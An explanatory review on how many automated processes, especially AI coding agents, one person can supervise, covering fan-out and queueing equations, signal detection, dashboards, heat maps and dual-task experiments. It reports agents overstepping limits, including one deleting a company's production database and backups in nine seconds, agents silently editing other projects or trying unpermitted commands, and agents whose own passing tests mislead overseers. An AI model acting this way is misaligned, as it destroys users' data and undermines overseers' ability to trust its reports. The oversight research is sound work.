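# How many automated processes one person can supervise, and whether dashboards and heat maps help

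## What it means to supervise many automated processes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine that does the work itself, watches it, and intervenes from time to time. Power-station operators and drone crews work this way, as do people who use AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks largely unaided. Security staff watching a bank of camera feeds and nurses watching patient signals on a screen do similar monitoring but have less control over what they watch. Any of them may have many processes to follow at once, which raises the question of how many one person can follow before missing problems.

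When a programmer runs a dozen coding agents on one computer, each in its own project, one agent can stray into another's project and edit files there without triggering an error message. The programmer, reading a different window, may not notice until he opens the second project and finds changes he doesn't recognise. *They share a disk* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes this kind of failure from experience. The blogger, who runs up to a dozen agents on a busy day, once lost an hour to changes he had no memory of making, and tracing them took longer than the work they had interrupted.

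Each agent's continuing output is a stream, and the person who watches the streams and can step in is the overseer. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe this kind of supervision as a loop in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The person gives commands to a computer, the computer acts on the task through actuators, sensors return the result to the computer, and displays show it to the person. One person can look after several machines because the person takes part in the loop only intermittently. The overseer knows the task only through the sensors and displays. Cummings and colleagues recount the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the control room had no indication of it. A coding agent's sensors are its logs, its test results and its own progress reports, and an edit in the wrong project may not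 show up in any of them.

Automated systems differ in how much they may do without a person's involvement. The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto one. When a person must approve every action, their workload grows in proportion to the number of actions. With a veto, they need to step in only when something looks wrong, so in theory one person can supervise far more processes, as long as they notice the cases that call for a veto.

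### Noticing, judging and intervening

Supervising an automated process involves at least three jobs: noticing that something is wrong, judging what it is and whether it matters, and stepping in with some effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and list what it requires. The relevant cues must reach the overseer, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must be available.

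A person can manage one of these jobs and fail at the next. At Three Mile Island, hundreds of alarms went off within a very short time, so the operators could hardly have missed that something was wrong, but they fixed on several wrong explanations and ignored readings that did not fit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, gives an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which software picks job applicants for interview and invites three of ten women and four of ten men. An overseer can see at once that the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but the overseer or a superior must often use their own discretion to decide whether the gap is unfair.

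A person overseeing an automated process can fail to intervene simply because there is too little time. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relates the founder's account that this took one call to the cloud provider and nine seconds. Even an overseer who understood the command immediately would have had to stop it within those nine seconds. A restriction set beforehand, such as withholding the permission to delete, does not depend on how quickly anyone reacts.

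The number of processes one person can supervise therefore depends on the job. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, often has several agents running in separate windows but can review and accept only one significant change at a time. How much he can judge also depends on the work, because code that follows his own detailed specification takes much less effort to review than code whose purpose he must first work out.

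Noticing trouble can scale further because software can do part of it, though how far depends on the kind of trouble. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 14 developers what prompted them to step in while running several agents. They named four signals: an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error, or taken unexpectedly long. Software can easily detect all four. But an agent that edits the wrong project gives none of these signals until it finishes, when it appears to have succeeded.

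### The choice of standard

The number of processes one person can supervise also depends on the overseer's goal. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work, is based on throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time. If throughput is the goal, another agent is worth starting as long as it adds more work than is lost by diverting attention from the others, even if it sometimes goes wrong. Someone who cares about the hit rate, the share of real problems the overseer notices, would refuse the same agent if it diverted so much attention that more problems went unnoticed.

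Response time is the interval between the start of trouble and effective action. A person who has an hour to respond can supervise many more coding agents than one who has ten seconds. If the task is to halt a deletion like the one at PocketOS after it has begun, the person may be unable to act in time even with one agent. Workload, the effort that supervision demands, also limits the number of agents, since people can keep up a pace for an hour that they could not keep up for a shift.

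Supervision can improve by one of these standards without improving by another. When Long and colleagues gave developers a tool for managing parallel agents, throughput rose but the developers' sense of control did not improve significantly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether people detect erroneous outputs, whether they override them, and how the system performs over the long term. A figure such as "one person to twelve agents" measures none of these.

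### Hits, false alarms and precision

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to distinguish events that indicate trouble from those that don't. As an invented example, suppose an overseer sees 1,000 events in a day, 20 of which are real problems.

| | Overseer reports a problem | Overseer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real problem | 16 | 4 | 20 |
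| Harmless event | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events wrongly reported as problems, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of reports that point to a real problem, is 16 out of 65, or about 25%. The same measures apply to an automated monitor, which is software, often an AI model, that scores a stream for signs of trouble.

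Three in four reports are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because harmless events far outnumber problems. If only two of the thousand events were real problems, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the overseer would report about 50 harmless events and fewer than two real problems.

Signal detection theory assumes that each event gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a problem, and that the overseer reports the event if that evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how much the evidence from real problems differs from the evidence from harmless events. Willingness to report is how low the overseer sets the threshold. Lowering it increases both hits and false alarms, but doesn't make the overseer better at distinguishing real problems from harmless events.

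If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal spread, sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the standard normal curve. For the overseer in the table, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A colleague with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has the same d′. She would catch 19 of the 20 problems, but she would also raise 196 false alarms, and her precision would be about 9%. From hit rates alone, then, nobody can tell whether a new display helped people to see problems or only made them quicker to report.

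Outside an experiment, the counts needed to evaluate an alarm are rarely complete. PHP Boy Scout, a blog, describes a simple alarm meant to catch stray edits. It recorded which projects had no pending changes and sent one report when any of them acquired some. In about a week it reported five projects, but in each of them an agent was doing the work it had been asked to do, so the alarm's precision as a fault detector was zero. Its hit rate is unknown because nobody had an independent list of the faults that occurred. The blogger still valued the alarm because it let him see that the five agents were all working in different places. The only problem he traced to its source that week was one he had caused himself by moving directories by hand.

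### Ways of displaying many streams

A wall of raw feeds, such as a bank of camera pictures or a row of terminal windows with agents' text scrolling past, shows every stream in full and leaves all the selecting to the overseer. One person cannot keep up with even a single stream of text. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five.

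Other displays, called summary displays, condense the streams. A dashboard of status indicators shows each stream's current state as a light, a label or a number. On the dashboard that Long and colleagues built, each task has a card that is blue while the agent runs, blinking yellow when it needs attention, and green when the work appears complete.

Such an indicator is only as reliable as the signal behind it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to software in successive stages, compared the agents' own tests with hidden ones. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, so a light that turned green when the agent's own tests passed would have been wrong in nearly half of those stages.

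An alert list shows only events, not the streams themselves, with one line for each time something crossed a threshold, often sorted by time or severity. An empty list can mean either that all is well or that the software that raises the alerts has stopped. PHP Boy Scout's alarm, for example, ran inside one agent session and stopped when that session ended.

A heat map is a grid in which colour stands for a number. For example, a heat map of one system's errors over a week could have a column for each day and a row for each hour, with each cell shaded by the number of errors. A stacked heat map has one row per stream, with time running across. The colour of each cell shows a value for that stream in that interval, such as a risk score from an automated monitor.

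In a hypothetical heat map of three coding agents over one morning, each agent has a row and each cell covers ten minutes, shaded from white for a low risk score to dark red for a high one. The top row is white except for one dark cell at 10:40, when the agent tried a command it had no permission to use. The middle row darkens gradually from white to moderate red by noon as the agent drifts from its instructions, so no cell differs much from its neighbours. The bottom row is entirely white. That agent may be doing excellent work, or it may be editing another agent's files in a way that the automated monitor does not score.

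The picture also depends on which score the designer shows in each cell. A nine-second burst at the maximum score takes up 1.5% of a ten-minute interval, so it barely tints a cell that shows the average score, but it turns a cell that shows the highest score dark red.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models use quantities such as how long a machine can run unattended to compute how many machines one person could serve. The result depends on the model's assumptions and is often an upper limit. Researchers have to observe people to find out whether they divide their attention as the equations require.

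In a laboratory experiment, researchers plant the problems, so they know how many there are and can calculate hit and false-alarm rates. They can also randomly assign people to different displays and attribute the difference in results to the display. But the tasks tend to be simple and the sessions short, and problems usually occur far more often than in a real job, where a week may pass without one. Simulated control rooms are closer to real work, but participants still expect something to happen, and nobody is harmed if they miss it.

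Working operations show the ratios of people to streams that organisations actually use. Those ratios depend on budgets, rules and tolerance for loss as well as the limits of attention. Without an independent count of missed problems, we cannot tell from the ratios whether staff catch what they should.

Logs have a similar gap. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified 16,118 episodes of misalignment between developer and agent in 20,574 recorded sessions. They counted an episode only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. Two annotators checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. But the data omit errors that developers missed or fixed without comment, so the logs can't be used to calculate what share of errors developers noticed.

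Interviews show what people do and why. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who described setting limits and agreeing on plans before an agent ran and reviewing its output afterwards. A study of screen-watching alone would leave out this work. However, people can't report errors they didn't notice, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company.

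Controlled studies of people using several AI agents most closely resemble the case of the programmer with a dozen sessions. In the study by Long and colleagues, 16 participants worked on short coding tasks, and each spent 80 minutes in the study. A study that short can compare two ways of working, but it cannot show how closely people still watch the agents after months of routine use.

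## Calculating how many processes one person can attend to

Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes before it needs help, and the overseer then spends 4 minutes reading its work and telling it what to do next. During those 20 minutes the overseer is free to do the same for five other agents, so one person can keep six going. Researchers who study teams of robots write this calculation as

FO = NT/IT + 1,

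where FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time (how long a machine works acceptably without attention), and IT is interaction time (how long the person must attend to a machine before leaving it again). In the example, 20/4 + 1 = 6. The 1 stands for the agent that has the overseer's attention at that moment.

A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time. Fan-out would rise to 11 if the agent ran for 40 minutes instead of 20, or if a better display let the overseer finish in 2 minutes instead of 4. Neglect time also depends on what the overseer considers acceptable. If the overseer wants to catch a wrong turn within five minutes, neglect time is five minutes and fan-out is about two, however long the agent could run without stopping.

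A fan-out of six leaves the overseer no spare time. The overseer has to start the agents four minutes apart and return to the first at minute 24, immediately after finishing with the sixth. If one interaction takes six minutes instead of four, each agent after it is idle for two minutes, and the overseer cannot make up the delay.

### Measuring neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is hard to measure because people rarely leave a machine alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), met this problem in a computer simulation where one person used a mouse to send robots through a maze to find targets. They first placed a robot at random, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck, but the resulting neglect times were much longer than those in actual use. On videotape, users redirected robots early when they saw them heading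 for a dead end, and often set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with long ones. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much a robot kept working while the user was attending to it.

They replaced neglect time with activity time, AT, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their equation is

FO = AT/IT.

If O is the share of the interaction time during which the machine keeps working, then AT = O × IT + NT. When O is 1, the two fan-out equations give the same answer. A car moves nearly the whole time its driver is steering it, so its O is about 1, and because its neglect time is very short, its fan-out is also about 1. A coding agent that stops working while the overseer reads its work has an O of 0, so its activity time is 20 minutes and FO is 20/4 = 5. The overseer still has six agents, but only five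 are working at any moment.

Adding robots until the team stops finding targets any faster measures fan-out directly, but it takes many runs. Olsen and Wood instead gave each person 18 robots, more than they thought anyone could handle, and counted how many were active on average. They could not observe interaction time, because users spend most of it thinking, so they divided activity time by fan-out (AT/FO) to get a figure they called interaction effort. If the equation holds, this figure should depend on the interface and not on how capable the robots are. Eight people each ran eight races for prize money, using three types of robot with the same controls.

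| Type of robot | Average number active | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The differences in interaction effort were not statistically significant, which supports the equation, although a test with eight people could easily miss a small difference. In a second competition with sparser obstacles, the planning robots' fan-out was 9.1 instead of 5.1, with the same robots and interface. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the robots. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%.

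Olsen and Wood also varied the speed of the bouncing robots. Slow robots need help less often, so people kept more of them active. Interaction effort rose with the number of active robots, from 2.53 with an average of 1.6 active to 3.51 with an average of 4.4. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to choosing which robot to attend to next and recalling what it was doing. If they are right, an interaction time measured with one or two machines is too short to use in a calculation for ten machines.

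### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

Both equations describe an overseer who comes to a machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting. A drone that needs help may have to wait in a queue while the overseer deals with another drone, or wait because the overseer has not realised that anything is wrong. Once the overseer turns to it, it waits again while they work out what to do. Interaction time already includes this last wait. The other two make up a waiting time, WT, which goes into the denominator:

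FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

If the agents in the example wait an average of six minutes for the overseer, fan-out falls from 6 to 20/(4 + 6) + 1 = 3.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets at set times. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed their plans when something unexpected happened. The display came in four versions, each with more automation than the last. The first was a table of times, and the second was a coloured timeline. The third added computer advice about busy periods ahead, and in the fourth the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Three people used each version in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and the other with 13.

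| Wait | What counted | Mean length |
|---|---|---:|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 82 s |
| Queue | A drone needed help while the operator was busy with another, and the operator then went straight to it | 35 s |
| Unnoticed problem | A drone needed help and the operator was not engaged in any task | 264 s |

Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into the equation, the estimated limit fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even with drones that armed and fired by themselves. Operators who had computer advice struggled because they spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule. They lost track of the drones and then faced long queues late in the session, when several difficult problems arose together.

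The percentages are rough because each is based on only three people. The correction also counts some time twice, because while one drone waits, the operator is handling another, and the equation already includes that interaction time. The wait times come from a fleet of four drones and would change with fleet size. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

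Operators lost most time in periods when the software recorded no activity from them, so they had time to deal with a problem but had not noticed it. The experiment could not separately measure the time people needed to reorient themselves after switching to another drone, so that time counted as part of the interaction.

### Random requests and queues

Even an overseer who notices every request immediately will keep agents waiting if requests come at irregular times. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, argued that a person can attend to only one thing at a time, and that queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, therefore suits the study of overload. The standard model for this case is the machine-repair queue, in which one mechanic looks after several machines that break down at random.

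Suppose again that each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, but that these times are now averages. Both times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the time already elapsed doesn't help predict how much remains. Each agent stops independently of the others, signals that it has stopped, and stays idle until the overseer has dealt with it. The overseer has no other work, handles one agent at a time, and moves to the next without delay.

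Let N be the number of agents and P(k) the share of the time during which k of them have stopped, counting the one that the overseer is dealing with. The other N − k are running, and each stops once in 20 minutes on average, so new requests arrive at a rate of (N − k)/20 a minute. A busy overseer finishes a quarter of an interaction a minute. Over a long period, the number of stopped agents must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back from k + 1 to k, so

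P(k + 1) × 1/4 = P(k) × (N − k)/20,

and therefore P(k + 1) = 0.2 × (N − k) × P(k).

With four agents, provisionally setting P(0) to 1 gives values of 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.192 and 0.0384 for k = 0 to 4, which add up to 2.5104. The true shares must add up to 1, so P(0) is 1/2.5104, or 39.8%. The overseer is therefore idle 39.8% of the time and busy the other 60.2%.

An overseer who is busy 60.2% of the time and takes 4 minutes over each interaction completes one every 6.65 minutes. With four agents, each gets a turn every 26.6 minutes on average. It spends 20 of those minutes running and 4 receiving attention, which leaves 2.6 minutes of waiting. The same steps for other numbers of agents give these results:

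| Agents | Overseer busy | Average wait before attention starts | Average number running |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 min | 4.9 |

Six agents on a perfectly regular schedule would never wait, so irregular timing causes the entire 5.7-minute wait. Increasing the number of agents from six to ten nearly triples the wait and adds less than one running agent on average. The average number running cannot exceed five, however many agents the overseer starts. Olsen and Wood's equation gives the same fan-out of five when agents stop while the overseer attends to them.

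Six or seven agents may still be worth running if only throughput matters. But with four agents, the average wait is already 2.6 minutes, which is far too long for an urgent request. With six, about 72% of requests arrive while the overseer is busy with another agent.

Another way to set a limit is by utilisation, the share of time that an overseer is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, utilisation stays below 70% with four agents and rises slightly above it with five, whereas the simple fan-out calculation allows six. The 70% figure is a rough guide, since a minute of hard diagnosis counts the same as a minute of routine approval. People who stay below it can also fail to notice trouble, as the inactive drone operators showed.

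### How often to look

A person watching a row of gauges may get no alerts and has to decide how often to look at each one. In the 1950s and 1960s John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, applied the sampling theorem from communication engineering to this problem. According to the theorem, reconstructing a varying signal from separate readings takes at least two readings per cycle of its fastest component. If a value rises and falls once a minute and someone checks it once a minute, they see the same number every time and may think it never changes.

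How often an overseer must look at a stream depends on its fastest meaningful change. If that change takes 60 seconds to complete a cycle, the overseer has to look every 30 seconds. If each look takes 3 seconds, including the move from one stream to the next, the overseer can attend to 30/3 = 10 such streams. When streams differ in speed, the total demand is the sum of the time each one takes. A stream with a 20-second cycle needs a look every 10 seconds, so it alone takes up 30% of the overseer's time.

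An observer who can read how fast a value is changing, as well as the value itself, needs only one look per cycle, which would raise the limit in the example to 20 streams. But the limit is much lower for brief events. To be sure of looking at the right stream during a nine-second event, such as the database deletion at PocketOS, an overseer who takes 3 seconds per look could watch only three streams.

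Senders tested his model by filming people's eyes as they watched dials with randomly moving pointers. *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reviews these experiments. In the first, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days. For every additional cycle per second in a pointer's movement, they looked at its dial 2.44 more times a second, not far from the two looks per cycle in his model. But when another five students watched six dials, the increase was only 0.61 looks a second.

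Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. They found about 0.6 additional looks per cycle, close to Senders's result. According to the fitted line, the students looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires and at the slowest more than three times as often.

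The students caught about half of the crossings, counting a key press within half a second of a crossing as a hit. On the slowest dial they caught only 31%, although they looked at it more often than the theorem requires. This is partly because the theorem is about reconstructing a signal from a complete series of readings, including later ones. A supervisor has to notice an event as it happens, and looking twice per cycle does not guarantee that.

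The eye tracker also recorded what each dial showed when people looked at it, which Senders's equipment could not do. People were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away, and a fast-moving pointer drew their gaze even on a dial that was usually slow, so they did not look at regular intervals. They matched their looks to the speed of the dials more closely when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen than when they were at the edges.

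Senders and colleagues suggested that an observer might use a dial's last reading to decide when to look at it again. The later results point to another cue, movement that people seem to see from the corner of the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by hiding everything on the screen except a circle slightly larger than one dial, which followed the viewer's gaze. The 33 participants watched the same videos, shortened to a minute, with and without this restriction. They made 0.47 additional looks per cycle when the full screen was visible, but only 0.095 when they could see one dial at a time, so under the restriction they looked at the fast dials only slightly more often than the slow ones.

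With the restricted view, participants' hit rate fell from 46.8% to 31.1%. Part of that fall may be because they were more reluctant to press the key, since false presses also dropped by about half. The arrangement of the dials changed from video to video, so participants had little chance to learn which ones were fast. People who watch the same display for weeks might rely less on peripheral vision. Still, a programmer who switches between full-screen windows also sees one stream at a time, and has no visual cue about when to return to the others.

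The sampling theorem also doesn't account for some streams mattering more than others. Eisma and colleagues describe a model published by Carbonell in 1966 that does. Each look at one instrument postpones a look at all the others, and the longer an instrument goes unchecked, the more likely it is that its value has passed a limit. Under the model, the overseer should look next at the instrument with the highest risk, which depends on that probability and on how serious the consequences of passing the limit would be. A slow stream that could cause serious damage may therefore need checking more often than a fast one that could not. To apply the rule, the overseer needs a reasonable idea of how often each stream goes wrong.

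### When the assumptions fail

Fan-out and the machine-repair queue both treat the machines as independent. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022), a study for the US aviation regulator, contrasts up to 100 delivery drones, which can each have a separate goal and need no coordination, with a team of up to 11 drones that have to work together to light controlled fires along a ridge. Instructing one drone in that team can require the supervisor to deal with the others too.

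Even machines with separate goals can stop at the same time if they depend on the same service. If an outage halts all six agents in the earlier example and each then needs 4 minutes of attention, the last one waits 20 minutes and the average wait is 10 minutes instead of 5.7. Coding agents that share files can also undo one another's work, and the number of pairs that could conflict grows faster than the number of agents, from 15 pairs with six agents to 45 with ten.

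The assumption that a machine signals when it needs help is false when a process goes wrong silently. An agent that is editing the wrong project, for example, does not join the queue for attention. If someone measures its neglect time as the time until it stops, the calculation counts the faulty run as useful work. Activity time can be overstated in the same way. Olsen and Wood could count movement as progress because a moving robot in their maze was always getting closer to its goal, but they point out that progress is harder to judge with more intelligent robots. If an agent spends 3 minutes on the right task and 17 on the wrong one, its apparent neglect time is 20 minutes, but its true neglect time is 3. With 4 minutes of interaction time, the apparent fan-out is 6 and the true fan-out is less than 2.

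An overseer can look for silent failures by checking agents that have not asked for help. On the regular schedule with six agents, a fault that begins at a random moment in a 20-minute run lasts ten minutes on average before the overseer next looks at the agent. Suppose the overseer adds a one-minute check halfway through each run, and the agent pauses for it. If the check always reveals the fault, the average delay falls to five minutes. But each agent now needs 5 minutes of attention in every 25, so fan-out falls from six to five.

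Cummings and Mitchell's correction allows for problems that the overseer fails to notice, but measuring the wait requires knowing when each problem began. They could measure it because their software tracked when a drone was in trouble. Even then, they counted a problem as unnoticed only while the operator was not engaged in another task, which excluded time when someone was busy with one drone and unaware that another needed help. Nobody has a complete record of when faults began in AI agents doing real work, so the measured waits leave out any fault that nobody found.

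In Senders's model, the overseer keeps checking every stream without waiting for requests for help, but the model assumes that each look shows the stream's state correctly. If the overseer checks each of ten streams every 30 seconds, a lasting fault goes unseen for 15 seconds on average when the first look reveals it. If each look has only a one-in-five chance of revealing the fault, independently of earlier looks, the average delay rises to 135 seconds. When the screen looks the same for a faulty run as for a good one, looking more often does not help, and the overseer needs a different source of information, such as an independent test or a record of which files each agent has changed.

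## Laboratory experiments on divided and sustained attention

The fan-out and queueing calculations assume that a person deals with one machine at a time. University of Washington Magazine's *There's no such thing as multitasking, according to business expert Sophie Leroy* makes a stronger claim, which is also a popular one, that people never do two things at once and only switch back and forth very fast. Psychologists have tested this with pairs of tasks so simple that a delay of a fraction of a second is easy to detect.

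### Two decisions at once

In the standard experiment, a person responds to two signals that come close together. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking* (Yue, Newton and Marois, 2025) describes a version in which 26 people had their brains scanned as they responded. In one task, they heard one of eight sounds and moved their eyes to the matching place on the screen. In the other, they saw one of eight colours and pressed the matching key. The second signal came either 1,500 milliseconds after the first, when people had usually finished responding to the first, or 300 milliseconds after it, while they were still choosing that response.

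When the gap between the two signals was long, people took 1,072 milliseconds to respond to the second signal, about as long as when it came alone. When the gap was short, they took 1,607 milliseconds, while their response to the first signal slowed by only 32 milliseconds. Psychologists call the delay in the second response the psychological refractory period. The two tasks used different senses and different muscles, so competition for the same sense or muscles cannot explain the delay.

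When two signals come close together, people respond more slowly to the second. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, explains this delay by a bottleneck. Each task has three stages: recognising the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. People can recognise one signal while they work on another task, but they can choose only one response at a time. Suppose recognition takes 100 milliseconds, choice 700 and movement 200, and the second signal comes 300 milliseconds after the first. The person recognises the second signal at 400 milliseconds but doesn't finish choosing the first response until 800. The second choice therefore starts 400 milliseconds late, and the person responds 1,400 milliseconds after the second signal instead of 1,000.

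If recognition takes equally long in both tasks, the delay equals the time needed for the first choice minus the gap between the signals. Yue and colleagues measured a 535-millisecond delay with a 300-millisecond gap, so the first choice would take about 835 milliseconds, most of the response time of just over a second.

Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer delays the next one by dawdling at the window, but not by counting their money slowly after leaving it. Similarly, when people had to make three key presses instead of one in the first task, the extra presses took 489 milliseconds but delayed the response to the second signal by only 64 milliseconds. A customer with a complicated request needs the same extra time at the window, however long they have queued. Likewise, when McCann and Johnston made the pairing of shapes and keys in the second task less natural,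 people responded about 60 milliseconds more slowly, whatever the gap between the two signals.

Memory retrieval also has to wait while a person chooses a response to another task, but some visual tasks do not. People could search for a green T among green Os and red Ts almost as accurately while choosing a response to a tone as after they had finished. But they had to finish choosing before they could compare the widths of two nearly equal boxes or mentally rotate a letter to see whether it was a mirror image. An overseer may therefore be able to spot a familiar warning while thinking about another agent, but probably cannot check an agent's work against its instructions at the same time.

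The brain scans fit this division. Yue and colleagues found that the sensory areas processed the two signals largely in parallel, while a network of frontal and parietal areas handled the two tasks one after the other. They also cite experiments in which people kept doing two tasks in turn even when doing both at once would have been more efficient and earned them money.

### Whether people can share their capacity

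A rival theory is that people divide a limited capacity between two choices and work on both at once, each more slowly. If they give nearly all of it to the first task, the results look just as they would if people did the tasks one at a time. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Miller, in *Evidence of Resource Sharing in the Psychological Refractory Period (PRP) Paradigm*, looked for a case in which the two theories' predictions differ. If there is a strict bottleneck, people give the first task their full capacity, so they should do it at least as fast as an equally difficult second task. If people share capacity, they may hold some back for the signal they know is coming, and respond to the first signal more slowly.

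In three online experiments with about 40 people each, the second signal came either 50 or 1,000 milliseconds after the first. Half the participants did the tasks in the opposite order, to cancel out differences in difficulty. The usual delay appeared in all three experiments, at 449, 387 and 359 milliseconds. But with the long gap, people responded faster to the second signal than to the first, taking 510 milliseconds against 620 in the first experiment, 528 against 631 in the second, and 515 against 698 in the third.

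In the first two experiments, people also made more errors in the second task, so they may have traded accuracy for speed. The third experiment showed no significant difference in errors. A bottleneck could also explain the results if people start each trial with two sets of rules in mind, which slows the first response, and need only one set after that. Mittelstädt and colleagues consider this explanation but still favour shared capacity.

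An overseer would not save time by sharing mental capacity between decisions. Suppose two agents each need a decision that takes four minutes of undivided thought. Someone who makes the decisions in turn finishes the first after four minutes and the second after eight. Someone who divides their capacity equally finishes both after eight minutes, so one agent waits longer and neither restarts sooner. The fan-out calculation is a reasonable approximation whether people make decisions in turn or share capacity between them.

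### What practice changes

Practice can almost eliminate the delay caused by doing two easy tasks together. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001), eight students said "one", "two" or "three" according to the pitch of a tone and pressed one of three keys according to the position of a letter O. They gave both tasks equal priority, could respond in either order and earned bonuses for speed. In the second session, when doing both tasks together, they spoke 121 milliseconds later and pressed the key 46 milliseconds later than in blocks with only one task. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, the differences had shrunk to 11 and 4 milliseconds.

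The delay returned when the same students had to put the tone first and the signals came at different times. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that people postpone a decision because of instructions or caution, and that no fixed bottleneck forces them to. But the key task was so quick that the students may have finished choosing a key before they needed to choose a word, which would hide any bottleneck. Tombu and Jolicœur (2004), in *Virtually No Evidence for Virtually Perfect Time-Sharing*, ran two experiments designed to minimise such confounding effects and again found statistically significant interference. Schumacher and colleagues' third experiment used a harder pairing of positions and keys. After six sessions, 11 new students still spoke 96 milliseconds later and pressed the key 56 milliseconds later on average, although some had almost no delay.

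Adding a third task also worsens performance. In *Multi-tasking costs in triple-task performance despite dual-task preparation*, Stefani, Sauter and Mack (2025) had 27 people press a key to indicate a circle's position, press a pedal to indicate its colour and say whether a tone was high or low.

| Tasks at once | Mean response time, first session | Mean response time, eighth session |
|---|---:|---:|
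| One | 691 ms | 487 ms |
| Two | 948 ms | 571 ms |
| Three | 1,150 ms | 631 ms |

Thirteen of the participants had already practised two of the tasks together for up to nine sessions. They began 239 milliseconds ahead of the others, but by the eighth session the difference had shrunk to 55 milliseconds and was not statistically significant. In that session, participants made fewer errors with three tasks than with one, so part of the remaining slowdown may reflect greater care.

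Schubert, Kübler and Strobach (2024), in *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, attribute part of the improvement to people learning to hold the rules for both tasks in mind from the start. In the studies they review, practising two tasks together usually helped more than practising them separately, but this advantage disappeared when the tasks were difficult. *Serial Modules in Parallel* is consistent with this, since people's thinking for the two tasks did not overlap in its three experiments with more demanding tasks. An overseer rarely meets the same decision 2,000 times, and software could probably make a decision that recurred that often by a fixed rule.

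### The cost of switching

Dealing with agents one after another also slows people down. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), Rogers and Monsell showed people pairs of characters such as "G7". People classified the letter twice, then the digit twice, and so on. They knew when each change was coming, but still took about a fifth of a second longer on the first trial after it. More time to prepare reduced the delay but did not eliminate it.

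A fifth of a second hardly matters in a four-minute interaction with a coding agent. Recalling what the agent was supposed to do and reading what it has done since take far longer. The overseer may also still be thinking about the agent they have just left. Leroy (2009) calls this attention residue in *Why is it so hard to do my work?* She concluded from two experiments that people need to stop thinking about one task before they can do well on the next, and that they find this hard.

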